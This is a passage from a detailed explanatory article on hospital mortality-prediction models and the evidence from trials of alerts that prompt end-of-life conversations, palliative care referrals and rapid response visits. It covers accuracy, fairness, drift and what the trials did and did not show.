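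The scores are also hard to reconcile with a test group in which half the people died. In such a group, the MCC is at least twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A balanced accuracy of 78.8% would therefore require an MCC of at least 0.576, but the team reports 0.413. Both scores include the team's correction for unknown outcomes, so the mismatch is only a hint that the share of deaths was not half.

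The make-up of the test group would affect the positive predictive value but not the balanced accuracy. A model that correctly identified 60% of the people who died and 96% of those who survived would also have a balanced accuracy of 78%. With a base rate of 1%, 13% of the people it flagged would die, almost four times the share in the first row of the table. A balanced accuracy of 78% is therefore not enough to work out how likely a person is to die if life2vec predicts her death.

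Hospital models also label many people high risk who survive the year. Epic's End of Life Care Index scores adults from 0 to 100, and 45 or more counts as high risk. Epic reported that 25% of people with high scores died within a year (the positive predictive value), in a population where about 1.5% did. Among the Stanford outpatients with metastatic cancer studied by Gensheimer and colleagues, 23% died within a year and the positive predictive value was 38%.

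The index was less useful at Stanford, although it looks better there. A high score meant a risk about 17 times the average in Epic's population, but less than twice the average among the Stanford patients. The AUC at Stanford was 0.73, compared with the 0.86 that Epic reported for cancer patients. Epic warns in its documentation that the index may suit cancer patients less well because it does not include cancer stage. Epic also explains that the score is not meant to be a calibrated probability, so a score of 45 does not mean a 45% risk.

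The index did better in a broader population. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists an AUC of 0.82 for the index in a study of 215,731 people aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States, 2.7% of whom died. Ranking people by risk is usually easier when many of them are plainly well.

Gensheimer and colleagues compared the index with Stanford's own cancer model, choosing a cut-off so that each flagged 484 of the 1,283 patients whose outcomes they knew. They report a positive predictive value of 65% for the Stanford model. That cannot be right, because 65% of 484 is 315 people and only 297 patients died. By their other figures, the model flagged 75% of the patients who died and did not flag 73% of those who survived, which implies a positive predictive value of about 46%. The Stanford model was still better than the index,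 but by a smaller margin than the published figure suggests.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

A model that is accurate on average can be much less accurate for some people. In the Stanford comparison, the Epic index was least accurate at ranking the oldest patients by risk, with an AUC of 0.70 for those over 72 and 0.81 for those aged 22 to 60. The differences by race were smaller, but some groups were too small to judge. With only 32 Black patients, the plausible range for their AUC was 0.57 to 0.94.

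Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, looked for such gaps at Stanford before the hospital decided how to use the index. They compared the index with doctors' answers to the surprise question rather than with actual deaths, and checked how many of the patients doctors considered at risk it also flagged.

Among inpatients with cancer, the index flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors considered at risk, or 27%. For Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other", it flagged 2 of 22. It flagged none of 13 for the men in that group, so if it had been used to prompt conversations, it would have prompted none for them.

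The numbers are small, and two oncologists on the research team supplied all the answers for this ward. The gap could mean that the index underestimated the men's risk or that the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the doctors considered Hispanic patients at risk about as often as others on the ward. On the general medical wards, doctors considered 18% of Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other" at risk, compared with 44% of patients overall, so their judgment is a less convincing standard there. The audit also relied on the hospital's records of race and ethnicity, which often differ from patients' own descriptions.

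Unequal care can distort predictions even when the records are accurate. For example, a disease might kill 40% of untreated patients within a year and 20% of treated ones. If everyone in one group got the treatment in the past, but only half of an equally ill second group did, the groups' death rates would have been 20% and 30%. A model with no record of the treatment, but with an input that tracks group membership, would give new patients in the second group a risk of 30%. Insurance status, one of the Epic index's 46 inputs, could be such an input.

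A calibration check by group would show no error, because 30% of the second group did die. But a new patient from that group who gets the treatment has a 20% risk, so the prediction is ten points too high because earlier patients did not receive that care. These numbers are invented. In a real model, the size of the effect would depend on how unequal the care was and how much the treatment helped.

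Unequal care can also make a prediction too low. Lu and colleagues cite a widely used algorithm that used past health spending to estimate illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. The direction of the error depends on the outcome developers choose to predict, because worse care raises deaths but may lower spending.

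The harm from an error also depends on what the hospital does with the flag. One of the ten staff members Lu and colleagues surveyed doubted that a model could be fair or unfair in itself. Flagging more people from one group could help them if it leads to a useful conversation, but could otherwise hurt them.

### When the patients change

A model's predictions also depend on when its training patients lived and died. They can become less accurate as time passes, which researchers call drift. Lu and colleagues cite models for acute kidney injury whose calibration worsened over the years. Barreñada and colleagues count such changes, and differences between hospitals and countries, as part of the uncertainty in every individual estimate.

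Suppose everyone's risk rises by half after a model is trained, perhaps because a new infection is spreading. The model's AUC hardly changes, but a patient it scores at 8% now has a risk of 12%. Her risk is above the 10% threshold, but the model does not flag her. Drift can also make a model overestimate risk. If a new drug halves deaths from a cancer, a model trained on older records will flag patients whose risk is no longer high.

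COVID-19 could change both who died and what the records contained. It added a cause of death that earlier records lacked, and the danger was greater for some patients than for others. It also kept many people away from clinics, where they would have had blood tests. When a patient has no recent blood result, the Stanford cancer model uses the average from its training data. If her albumin has fallen sharply, the average makes her look healthier than she is, and the model may not flag her. A cancer model could therefore miss more dying patients even though nobody had altered it. The Pennsylvania trial covered visits up to 20 April 2020, so only its last weeks fell within the pandemic.

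Hospitals can monitor a model and retrain it, as Barreñada and colleagues recommend, but they cannot know whether a 180-day prediction was right until 180 days have passed. For life2vec's predictions, the wait is four years. Until then, staff can watch for early signs of a problem, such as a sudden fall in the number of flags or in the number of blood tests feeding into the model.

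## Alerts that ask clinicians to talk with patients about dying

The woman with lung cancer gains nothing from her score unless somebody acts on it. Katherine Courtright, the doctor who led the study of Palliative Connect, says in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that "predictive models on their own do not improve care." Hospitals have built several kinds of alert that use a score to prompt a conversation or a referral, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials.

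### From the score to the note

At least three months before the first message, every clinician in the 2019 trial at the Pennsylvania clinics had trained with the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a set of questions and suggested wording from Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston.

Each Thursday, as Manz and colleagues describe, the clinician received an email comparing the number of conversations she had held in the previous four weeks with her colleagues' numbers. A link in the email opened the list of flagged patients for the coming week. Beside each name, the page showed who had written up any earlier conversation and when, with a box to tick to opt out of a reminder. A clinician who left the box unticked, even because she was busy or undecided, got a text message on the morning of the visit, unless the patient had had a conversation in the past two months.

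The oncologist could then hold the conversation that day, put it off, or decide that the patient did not need one. If she held it, she had to write it up on the guide's template, in the right part of the record. In their first analysis, the researchers counted notes that appeared within 28 days of the visit. This method misses good conversations that nobody wrote up, and it counts documented ones even if they were hurried. Nearly all trials of these alerts rely on notes or referrals in the same way.

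### What the message shows, and to whom

Hospitals disagree about whether staff should see a patient's predicted risk as a number. Stanford chose not to show it on its general medical wards. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying within 12 months and updates the estimate daily. A column in the electronic patient list marks a patient as high risk or stays blank. The team left out the number because it had not tuned the model for calibration and because staff did not need an exact risk to decide whether to start a conversation.

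The team had also found that clinicians often disagreed with a prediction or thought it added nothing new, so it asked staff to respond to a flag whether or not they agreed. Any trained member of the ward team, including an occupational therapist, could begin the conversation, but only a physician could discuss prognosis. Non-physicians contributed to 42% of the completed conversations. Between July 2020 and January 2022 the model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. Stanford aimed for a documented conversation in 10% of the flagged stays and kept to that target. The pilot had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of these conversations would have happened anyway.

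According to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023), clinicians in Stanford's cancer clinics received an email every Sunday night listing the coming week's patients with metastatic cancer. The email gave each patient's predicted survival as a range, such as 0 to 6 months or 6 to 12 months, and prioritized patients with a predicted survival of two years or less and no recent note about prognosis. Lay care coaches then phoned or messaged these patients and went through every part of the conversation guide except prognosis, which they left to the clinician. Stanford told clinicians not to use the predictions to choose treatment.

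Stanford does not explain why it treated the two settings differently. One possible reason is that everyone on a ward sees the patient list, whereas the emails went only to the clinicians who had to discuss prognosis. Stanford Medicine reports that seeing the model's estimates made clinicians more confident in their own estimates and more willing to discuss them. Even so, when a clinician wrote a prognosis note for a priority patient, it typically came 65 days after the first email. About 25% of patients in the pilot completed advance care planning, compared with 3.7% of the hospital's cancer patients overall. The clinics were not chosen at random, and the pilot also included the coaches, so it is unknown how much of the difference the model caused.

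*Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows* describes an alert at City of Hope, a cancer centre in southern California. The alert interrupts a doctor who is signing orders for a flagged inpatient with no recent note about goals of care. It displays the predicted risk of death within 90 days and the six factors that contributed most to it, then asks how likely the doctor thinks death is, on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The doctor has just seen the score, so the answer is probably not an independent judgment. The alert suggests a social work consultation and offers palliative care as an option. A doctor who orders neither has to choose a reason. When a flagged patient moves to intensive care, both consultations are already selected on the order form.

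In all of these designs, staff time limits how many patients the alert can cover. Pennsylvania capped each list at six patients. Another alert at City of Hope asks social workers to help patients complete an advance directive. Roberts and colleagues accept that low-risk patients could also benefit from a directive, but they set a higher threshold to keep the work manageable. Over eight months, 44% of the patients this alert flagged died within 90 days, and it flagged 34% of the patients who died.

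### The Pennsylvania trials

The 2019 trial was a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign clinics, wards or clinicians instead of individual patients. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly chosen time. No clinic received the new messages for the first four weeks. Two of the eight clinic groups then joined every four weeks, so that all had the messages by week 17, and the researchers followed everyone until week 40. The hospital's ethics board waived the requirement for patients' consent.

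While a clinic waited its turn, the software scored its patients without showing anyone the results, so the researchers had flagged patients for comparison. Clinicians in the waiting clinics also kept getting weekly emails about how many conversations they had, as they had for about a year. The trial therefore compared the lists, the texts and a revised email with the existing email.

Manz and colleagues report these results at 40 weeks:

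| Outcome | Before the messages | With the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients' visits that led to a conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Unflagged patients' visits that led to a conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

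The rise in conversations was large and lasted through the 24 weeks after the last clinics joined. Conversations also rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of visits among people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. But more than 86% of flagged patients' visits still led to no documented conversation. Some of those patients were probably not as ill as the model predicted, and some clinicians may have talked with patients without using the template.

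Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged. These patients accounted for 752 of the 1,262 conversations held after the messages began, a similar share to before (99 of 158). The rate of conversations roughly quadrupled for flagged patients and more than tripled for unflagged ones. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians got used to thinking about mortality in general. The weekly email may also have contributed, because it counted conversations with any patient, flagged or not. Either way, much of the increase did not depend on the model identifying the right patients.

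Clinicians also responded very differently from one another. In Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*, Ravi Parikh, one of the trial's researchers, says that a small number of physicians accounted for most of the increase. Others doubted the flags because some flagged patients did not seem high risk to them. So a flagged patient's chance of having a conversation depended a good deal on her oncologist.

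The fall in late cancer treatment is the trial's most important result for patients, but it is weaker than it looks because it rests on few patients. The researchers counted chemotherapy and checkpoint inhibitors (drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer) given in the last 14 days of life, when treatment rarely helps and often causes suffering. Before the messages began, 24 of 231 patients who died had received such treatment. At the later rate of 7.5%, about 17 would have, a raw difference of about seven patients.

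After adjusting for clinic and time period, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.25, where 1 means no difference. The raw figures give about 0.70, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the adjustment. That adjustment is hard to check because every clinic had the messages from week 17, leaving none for comparison. Among flagged patients alone, late treatment fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. A real reduction is plausible, but the trial does not establish how large it was.

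Hospice use, intensive care and deaths in hospital did not change, and the researchers did not measure patients' quality of life, mood or distress.

The first trial could not separate the effects of the emails, lists and texts. In a trial published in 2024, which ran from September 2021 to March 2022, Takvorian and colleagues kept the texts for all clinicians and tested two additions. They randomly assigned 66 clinical teams to receive weekly comparisons with their peers or not. Separately, they randomly assigned 4,450 patients, all with a predicted risk of 10% or more, to receive a three-question survey before their visit or not. The survey was meant to get patients thinking about the conversation.

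| Group | Conversation within 6 months | Referral to palliative care | Aggressive care, among those who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders only | 11.2% | 8.4% | 46.9% |
| Reminders and peer comparisons | 11.5% | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Reminders and patient survey | 11.5% | 8.1% | 39.5% |
| Reminders and both | 14.1% | 7.6% | 42.7% |

Neither addition made a difference alone. Together they raised the conversation rate by 2.9 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. The trial defined aggressive care as chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, a hospital stay in the last 30, or hospice enrolment in the last three. The differences in aggressive care could easily be due to chance, and the trial enrolled fewer patients than planned, so it may have missed a modest effect.

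Peer comparisons seem to add little. Clinicians in the first trial had received them for a year and were still holding conversations at about 1% of visits. The lists and texts more likely caused the rise, and Manz and colleagues suspect that the opt-out reminder mattered most.

Reminders also seem to have a limited effect. In the first trial, 13.5% of flagged patients' visits led to a conversation. In the second, 11.2% of patients who got only the reminders had one within six months, possibly over several visits. The comparison is rough, partly because patients in the second trial were less ill, with a typical predicted risk of about 18% rather than one in three. Still, more than 80% of them had no documented conversation. Takvorian and colleagues mention a more intensive programme that gave patients and clinicians communication tips and raised documented conversations from 17% to 62%.

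Researchers can also trigger the reminder without a mortality model. Manz, who led the first Pennsylvania trial, has since run one at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, in which a decision to start a treatment associated with a poor prognosis triggers the reminder. HealthDay's *Patient Clinician Directed Nudges Increase Rates of Serious Illness Conversations* (2026) reports that prompting clinicians and patients together again led to more conversations. Oncologists can easily understand this rule, and the reminder comes when there is a decision to make. Unlike the Pennsylvania model, the rule cannot flag a patient who is declining but not starting a new treatment.

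### Whose conversation counts: the Duke trial

The Pennsylvania trials took place in outpatient clinics. On a hospital ward, several clinicians look after the same patient, and any of them may raise the subject of dying. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) tested alerts for hospital inpatients in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*. Between September 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 70 attending physicians at an academic medical centre to receive alerts or not. When the model predicted that an admitted patient had a high risk of dying both within 30 days and within six months, physicians in the alert group got an email and a page recommending that they discuss advance care planning with the patient and write a note. The trial covered 314 high-risk patients.

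The physicians who received alerts documented a conversation with 34.7% of their patients, compared with 19.6% in the other group. When the researchers counted notes by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second comparison matters more to a patient, who probably cares more about whether anyone talked with her than about which doctor wrote the note. The alerts may mainly have moved the task from a colleague to the attending physician, or they may have led to more conversations but the trial was too small to confirm it. The results are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a note from any clinician to twice the odds. Having the attending physician lead the conversation may still be worthwhile, since that doctor is responsible for the patient's treatment and can change it.

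The benefit of an alert also depends on how often clinicians have these conversations without one. At Duke, more than four in ten high-risk patients had a note even when their physician got no alert. In the Pennsylvania clinics, without alerts, about one in thirty visits by flagged patients had one.

### Alerts that bring in a specialist

Other alerts prompt a palliative care consultation, so that a specialist holds the conversation. One such system, Palliative Connect, was used on the general medical wards of a Philadelphia hospital. *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (Courtright, Chivers and colleagues, 2019) reports that it ordered an opt-out consultation on the second day in hospital for patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 30%.

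The study compared 134 admissions over eight weeks with 138 similar ones from before the system started. The number of patients who had a consultation almost quadrupled, from 22 (16%) to 85 (63%). Accounts of the study usually give the increase as 74%, which is the 63 extra consultations divided by the later total of 85 instead of the original 22. Specialists also saw patients sooner, after a median of 1.2 days instead of 2.6. Advance care planning notes rose from 17% to 28%, and referrals to palliative care at home from 7% to 17%. The change in hospice referrals could be due to chance, and patients were no more likely to change their instructions about resuscitation.

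Because this was a before-and-after study, something else that changed at the hospital could explain the results. That is unlikely for the jump in consultations, which was large and sudden, but the smaller changes are less certain.

The patients' doctors accepted 57% of the consultations and declined the rest. According to Penn Medicine, some who declined believed they were already meeting the patient's needs, or that the patient had none at the time. After a doctor accepted, no patient or caregiver refused. That is encouraging, though doctors may have accepted mainly for patients they expected to agree.

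At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, staff reviewed a model's predictions before contacting a patient's doctors. The model predicts the need for palliative care, not death. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling* (Wilson, Philpot and colleagues, 2021) sets out how staff were to use it. On weekdays an operator watched the scores, removed unsuitable patients and emailed the top 12 to the palliative care team, which had agreed on that number because it could review 12 patients in a day. A specialist then decided whether each patient needed help and, if so, suggested a referral to the doctors in charge.

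Mayo tested this system in 12 nursing units at two hospitals between August 2019 and November 2020. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports that the consultation rate was 1.44 times as high with the tool as without it. Patients in the tool group were also less likely to return to hospital within 60 or 90 days, which would interest a hospital financially too. The researchers treat the finding about returns to hospital as exploratory. They analysed only 1,717 of the 2,544 randomised patients, and leaving out the rest can undo the balance that randomisation creates.

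The same approach was harder outside the hospital. For Mayo's primary care trial, Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues trained a model on the records of people previously referred to palliative care (*Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, 2023). Every week, two specialists were to review the 40 highest-scoring patients and message the family doctors of those they thought suitable for palliative care.

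The trial's results came out in 2026. The specialists reviewed 934 patients from a practice of well over 100,000 and sent messages about 142 of them. The family doctors ordered consultations for 72, and 37 patients had one before the trial ended. Family doctors ordered consultations considerably sooner with the messages than without them. The consultations took place only a little sooner, and the evidence for that was weaker. Advance care planning notes did not increase.

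In the trial team's survey, family doctors' most common reason for not referring a patient was that the patient was not interested. In the Philadelphia hospital, nobody had refused. The difference may come from how the offer was made. A specialist comes to an inpatient's room and explains the service, whereas someone at home has to agree to another appointment, often with only a vague or mistaken idea of what palliative care is.

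### Do the conversations change later care?

Hospitals send these alerts because they expect a documented conversation to lead to better care. Stanford Medicine makes the usual argument that advance care planning helps patients work out and share their goals, brings later care closer to those goals and reduces intensive treatment near death.

The American palliative care doctors Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold challenged this in a 2021 *JAMA* article, *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* They argued that planning works only if a long series of steps goes right. People must know what they would want in a situation they have never been in, and must still want it when the time comes. Someone has to record their wishes, and the doctors on duty have to find the record and apply it to circumstances it may not fit. They concluded that decades of research had not shown that planning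 gives people care that matches their wishes, and recommended preparing clinicians and families to make good decisions when the need arises.

Defenders of advance care planning replied that researchers had judged it by an outcome that is very hard to measure, because patients' wishes change and are poorly recorded. They added that a conversation can prepare a family and ease distress even if it doesn't change treatment. In a 2022 *JAMA* article, Jacobsen, Bernacki and Paladino proposed shifting the emphasis to talking with patients about the illness they already have.

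Some trials also support defenders of the alerts. In a 2010 study in Melbourne, Detering and colleagues assigned 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over to planning with a trained facilitator or to usual care. Among the patients who died within six months, doctors knew and followed the wishes of 25 of 29 in the planning group and 8 of 27 in the usual-care group. These numbers are small, and a trained facilitator gives patients much more help than a text message sent to a busy oncologist.

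The case of Julia Smith's patient with breast cancer could support either side. An earlier conversation might have kept the patient off the ventilator. But Smith and the patient's husband agreed on what to do once the situation was clear, and Morrison and his colleagues want doctors to get better at making that kind of decision.

The criticism applies only partly to the Pennsylvania messages, because serious illness conversations also cover present care. But Manz and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which researchers trained clinicians to use the same conversation guide. Patients became less anxious and depressed, though the trial did not show that their care matched their wishes better, and the training did not change care near the end of life. The best-supported benefit of these conversations is therefore reduced anxiety and depression, which the Pennsylvania, Duke and Mayo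 trials did not measure.

Those trials counted notes, referrals, hospital stays and treatments near death, but none compared the care patients received with the care they had asked for. Takvorian and colleagues acknowledge that a note is a poor measure of the quality of a conversation and of whether care followed the patient's goals. A fall in chemotherapy near death doesn't show that care followed those goals either. The fall is good news if the patients did not want the treatment, but 62% of respondents to the 2024 survey were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer.

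The evidence for palliative care itself is stronger. In a 2010 trial by Temel and colleagues, 151 people with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer received standard care, either alone or with regular palliative care visits. According to *The PALLI-AI Framework*, the group with palliative care had better quality of life and mood and less aggressive treatment near the end of life. Their median survival was also longer, at 11.6 months compared with 8.9. But a 2017 Cochrane review by Haun and colleagues, which pooled seven trials in advanced cancer, found only a small improvement in quality of life and no clear effect on survival.

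That evidence supports alerts only if they get people into palliative care early and keep them there. Patients in the 2010 trial saw palliative care specialists about once a month from soon after diagnosis, and they qualified because they had the disease, not because of a high predicted risk. A reminder that leads to one conversation with an oncologist is a different treatment. In the 2024 Pennsylvania trial, none of the additions increased referrals to palliative care. Palliative Connect and the Mayo hospital system come closer, but they reach people already in hospital, often late in their illness.

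A much larger trial should give a better answer on hospital patients. Its registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes a plan to assign 48 hospitals in two US health systems to one of three approaches to palliative care, one of them standardised usual care. The trial will enrol more than 78,000 inpatients with a predicted risk of at least 70% of dying within a year. This high threshold keeps the number of patients manageable for staff, but it may identify them later in their illness than the trials of early palliative care did.

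## Risk of death, need for comfort care and benefit from treatment

Many hospitals choose patients for palliative care by their predicted risk of death, although palliative care treats symptoms and distress, which a risk of death does not measure. Other hospitals use a similar score to get staff to the bedside in time to save a patient's life, but the score does not measure how much treatment would help her. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

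- The risk of death is what a mortality prediction estimates, and it assumes the care that similar patients usually get.
- The need for comfort care is the pain, breathlessness, fear or other trouble that palliative care could relieve now.
- The benefit from treatment is the treatment effect, which is a person's risk of dying without the treatment minus the risk with it.

Each of these invented patients would come first on a different measure:

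| Patient | Risk of dying within a year, untreated | Risk if treated | Need for comfort care now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who feels well but has pancreatic cancer that has spread | 85% | 75% | Low |
| A woman in severe pain from a slow-growing breast cancer in her bones | 10% | 7% | High |
| A man with a blood infection that antibiotics can cure | 50% | 8% | Short-lived |

A list ordered by risk of death puts the man with pancreatic cancer at the top. If the woman is having treatment, the 10% threshold used in the Pennsylvania clinics would exclude her, although she is the one in severe pain. Treatment lowers the risk of death by 42 percentage points for the man with the infection and by 10 for the man with cancer.

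People near death often have symptoms too, so their risk of death is a rough guide to their need for comfort care. Risk is also easier to predict than need or benefit, because hospitals and governments record deaths and developers can train a model on those records. Pain gets into the record only if somebody asks about it and writes down the answer. Nobody can record how much a treatment benefits a single person, because she either has it or does not, and the other outcome never happens. Researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing groups.

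### How well risk stands in for need

*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* describes a 2022 survey of primary care doctors at four practices of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The survey is unusual in directly testing whether predicted risk of death can be used in place of patients' needs. The researchers ran eight models on patients with chronic illnesses such as heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, excluding cancer patients. They flagged anyone to whom at least one model gave a 50% or higher chance of dying within a year. Each doctor received a list of up to 20 of their own patients, half of them flagged, and marked what each patient needed without knowing which were flagged.

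Of the 66 doctors, 20 took part, and they assessed 284 patients. The counts of unflagged patients in the last three rows follow from the survey's published percentages:

| The doctor thought the patient needed | Flagged (145 patients) | Not flagged (139 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| A serious illness conversation | 123 (85%) | 56 (40%) |
| A specialist palliative care consultation | 35 (24%) | 8 (6%) |
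| Palliative care at home | 27 (19%) | 4 (3%) |
| A talk about hospice | 17 (12%) | 2 (1%) |

The flag was a fairly good reason to offer a conversation, since the doctors disagreed for only 22 of the 145 flagged patients. They considered 14 of those 22 stable or robust for their age or illness, and two already had palliative care. The flag was a much poorer reason for anything more. The flagged patients included 17 of the 19 who needed a talk about hospice, but the doctors would have considered it wrong to raise hospice with about seven in eight flagged patients.

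The larger problem is that 56 unflagged patients also needed a conversation. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, but in a practice where most patients are unflagged, a need in 40% of them would account for most of the conversations doctors thought necessary.

The survey measured doctors' opinions and did not include patients, so a patient whose doctor did not know about her pain would count as having no need for palliative care. Fewer than a third of the doctors answered, and those who did may have been the most interested in the subject. The survey therefore supports using a mortality flag as a prompt to find out what someone needs, but it is weak evidence about how many needs the flag misses.

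### Referral by need in Tennessee

A hospital can instead score patients' need for palliative care, without predicting death. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested this in a network of cancer clinics in Tennessee, on patients with lung cancer or a cancer of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. Their software gave patients points for each reason for palliative care it found in their records, using a list adapted from a US cancer guideline. Patients with stage IV cancer qualified with one point, and those with stage III cancer needed two.

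The researchers randomly assigned seven clinics to the new system and eight to usual care, with 562 patients in all. Every Sunday the software searched the records of patients due in the following week, and a member of the research team checked the results. In the seven clinics, the patient's clinicians then received a message explaining why the patient qualified. They had 48 hours to opt out, and the message asked for a reason if they did. Otherwise a nurse coordinator phoned the patient, introduced palliative care from a script and offered a visit.

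Clinicians opted out for only 31 of the 296 patients in these clinics. Their most common reason, given for 12 patients, was that the patient's symptoms or physical condition were not bad enough. Of the other 265 patients, 166 accepted the offer. Within 12 weeks, 44% of the 296 had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% in the usual-care clinics.

That is a much larger change than the text reminders produced in Pennsylvania, although the two trials measured different outcomes. If an oncologist in Tennessee did nothing, the patient was in effect referred and somebody else made the phone call, whereas an oncologist in Pennsylvania still had to find the time and the words for a hard conversation.

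The trial cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the automatic referral, because no clinic had one without the other. Some of its results suggest that the referral caused most of the increase in visits. Visits rose about as much among patients with three points or fewer (from 8% to 44%) as among those with more (from 10% to 45%). The rise was larger among patients not recorded as non-Hispanic White (from 4% to 53%) than among those who were (from 9% to 41%). That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if oncologists refer some groups less often when the decision is theirs.

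*A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (Massa, Zecca and colleagues, 2026) supports the same reading. It describes a digital form at a cancer centre in Milan that measures need more directly than the Tennessee score. Before each visit, a nurse asked the patient about symptoms and distress using standard scales. The oncologist then added information about prognosis, the patient's preferences and the complexity of the case. The form had no threshold and made no recommendation, so the oncologist alone decided whether to refer the patient.

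Over 24 weeks, 21% of the 190 patients enrolled after the form was introduced were referred, compared with 20% of the 190 enrolled before. In the later group, patients with breast or prostate cancer were referred earlier, but quality of life did not differ between the groups. The study compared two periods in one hospital, and the later patients were fitter to begin with, though the researchers adjusted for this. Even so, a good measure of need seems to do little to get more patients to a specialist if the next step still depends on a busy doctor.

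It is harder to tell whether the Tennessee patients felt better. On a quality-of-life questionnaire scored from 0 to 56, the change over 24 weeks differed between the groups by half a point. The researchers report a confidence interval that excludes zero and a p-value consistent with chance, which cannot both be right. Only 78 patients answered at 24 weeks. The survey compared patients who had received palliative care with a random selection from the usual-care clinics, so it was not a true randomised comparison. Patients who saw a specialist typically had about three visits, fewer than in some of the trials that found an improvement.

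Of the patients who died, 6.5% in the referral clinics (six patients) had received chemotherapy or another cancer drug in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% (14 patients) in the other clinics. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. The share who entered hospice in their last three days did not clearly change.

The patients' own answers to the coordinator are some of the best evidence about need. More than a third of those offered a visit declined. Only four gave a reason, and two of them said their symptoms were under control. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that their software may also have missed people in need, such as those in pain or with an exhausted carer at home, because its only information from patients themselves came from screening questions about depression and distress.

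### The same kind of score used to treat more

Hospitals also use risk scores to prevent deaths. As well as the End of Life Care Index, Epic sells a Deterioration Index, which estimates the chance that a patient will need an emergency team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die during the hospital stay. The software recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes, using vital signs, blood tests, nurses' assessments and age.

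RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected this index to its rapid response teams. When a patient's score reaches about 60, an alert goes straight to the team's phones. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises the results, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 and cover 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the alerts began, the team went to the bedside in 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays, up from 25.3%. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

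If the alerts caused the whole fall in the death rate, they prevented one death for every 22 high-risk patients. But this was a before-and-after study, so other improvements may explain some of the fall. The mix of high-risk patients may also have changed. If nurses began recording vital signs more often, for example, more patients who were only mildly ill could have reached a score of 60, and the death rate would have fallen without anyone being saved.

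The published raw numbers imply that the odds of death fell by about 24%. After the researchers adjusted for differences in risk, the reduction was 18%, so some of the raw fall probably occurred because the later patients were less ill. The adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the reduction, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that.

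An even weaker design compares patients whose clinicians acted on an alert with patients whose clinicians did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 paper, uses this design and reports that cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients whose clinicians acted within 24 hours. But clinicians may have had good reasons not to act, for instance because a patient was dying and had refused further treatment. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but these mostly did not include the clinicians' reasons.

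#### Toronto: a comparison group and a difficult outcome

Researchers can strengthen a before-and-after study by following similar wards that did not get the alerts. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) did this for CHARTWatch, an early warning system on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The study covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist medical units without alerts, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the comparison units from the change on the ward with alerts.

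The subtraction gives the effect of the alerts only if both sets of wards would have changed in the same way without them. That is hard to check because CHARTWatch went live in autumn 2020, when general medicine was the main ward for COVID-19 patients outside intensive care and the hospital had moved patients and set up new teams.

University of Toronto (2024) reports a 26% fall in "unanticipated mortality" on the ward. The study counted only non-palliative deaths, excluding patients whom staff had already moved to palliative care. This is a sensible way to look for deaths that treatment might have prevented, but the number can fall either because fewer patients die or because staff move more patients to palliative care before they die.

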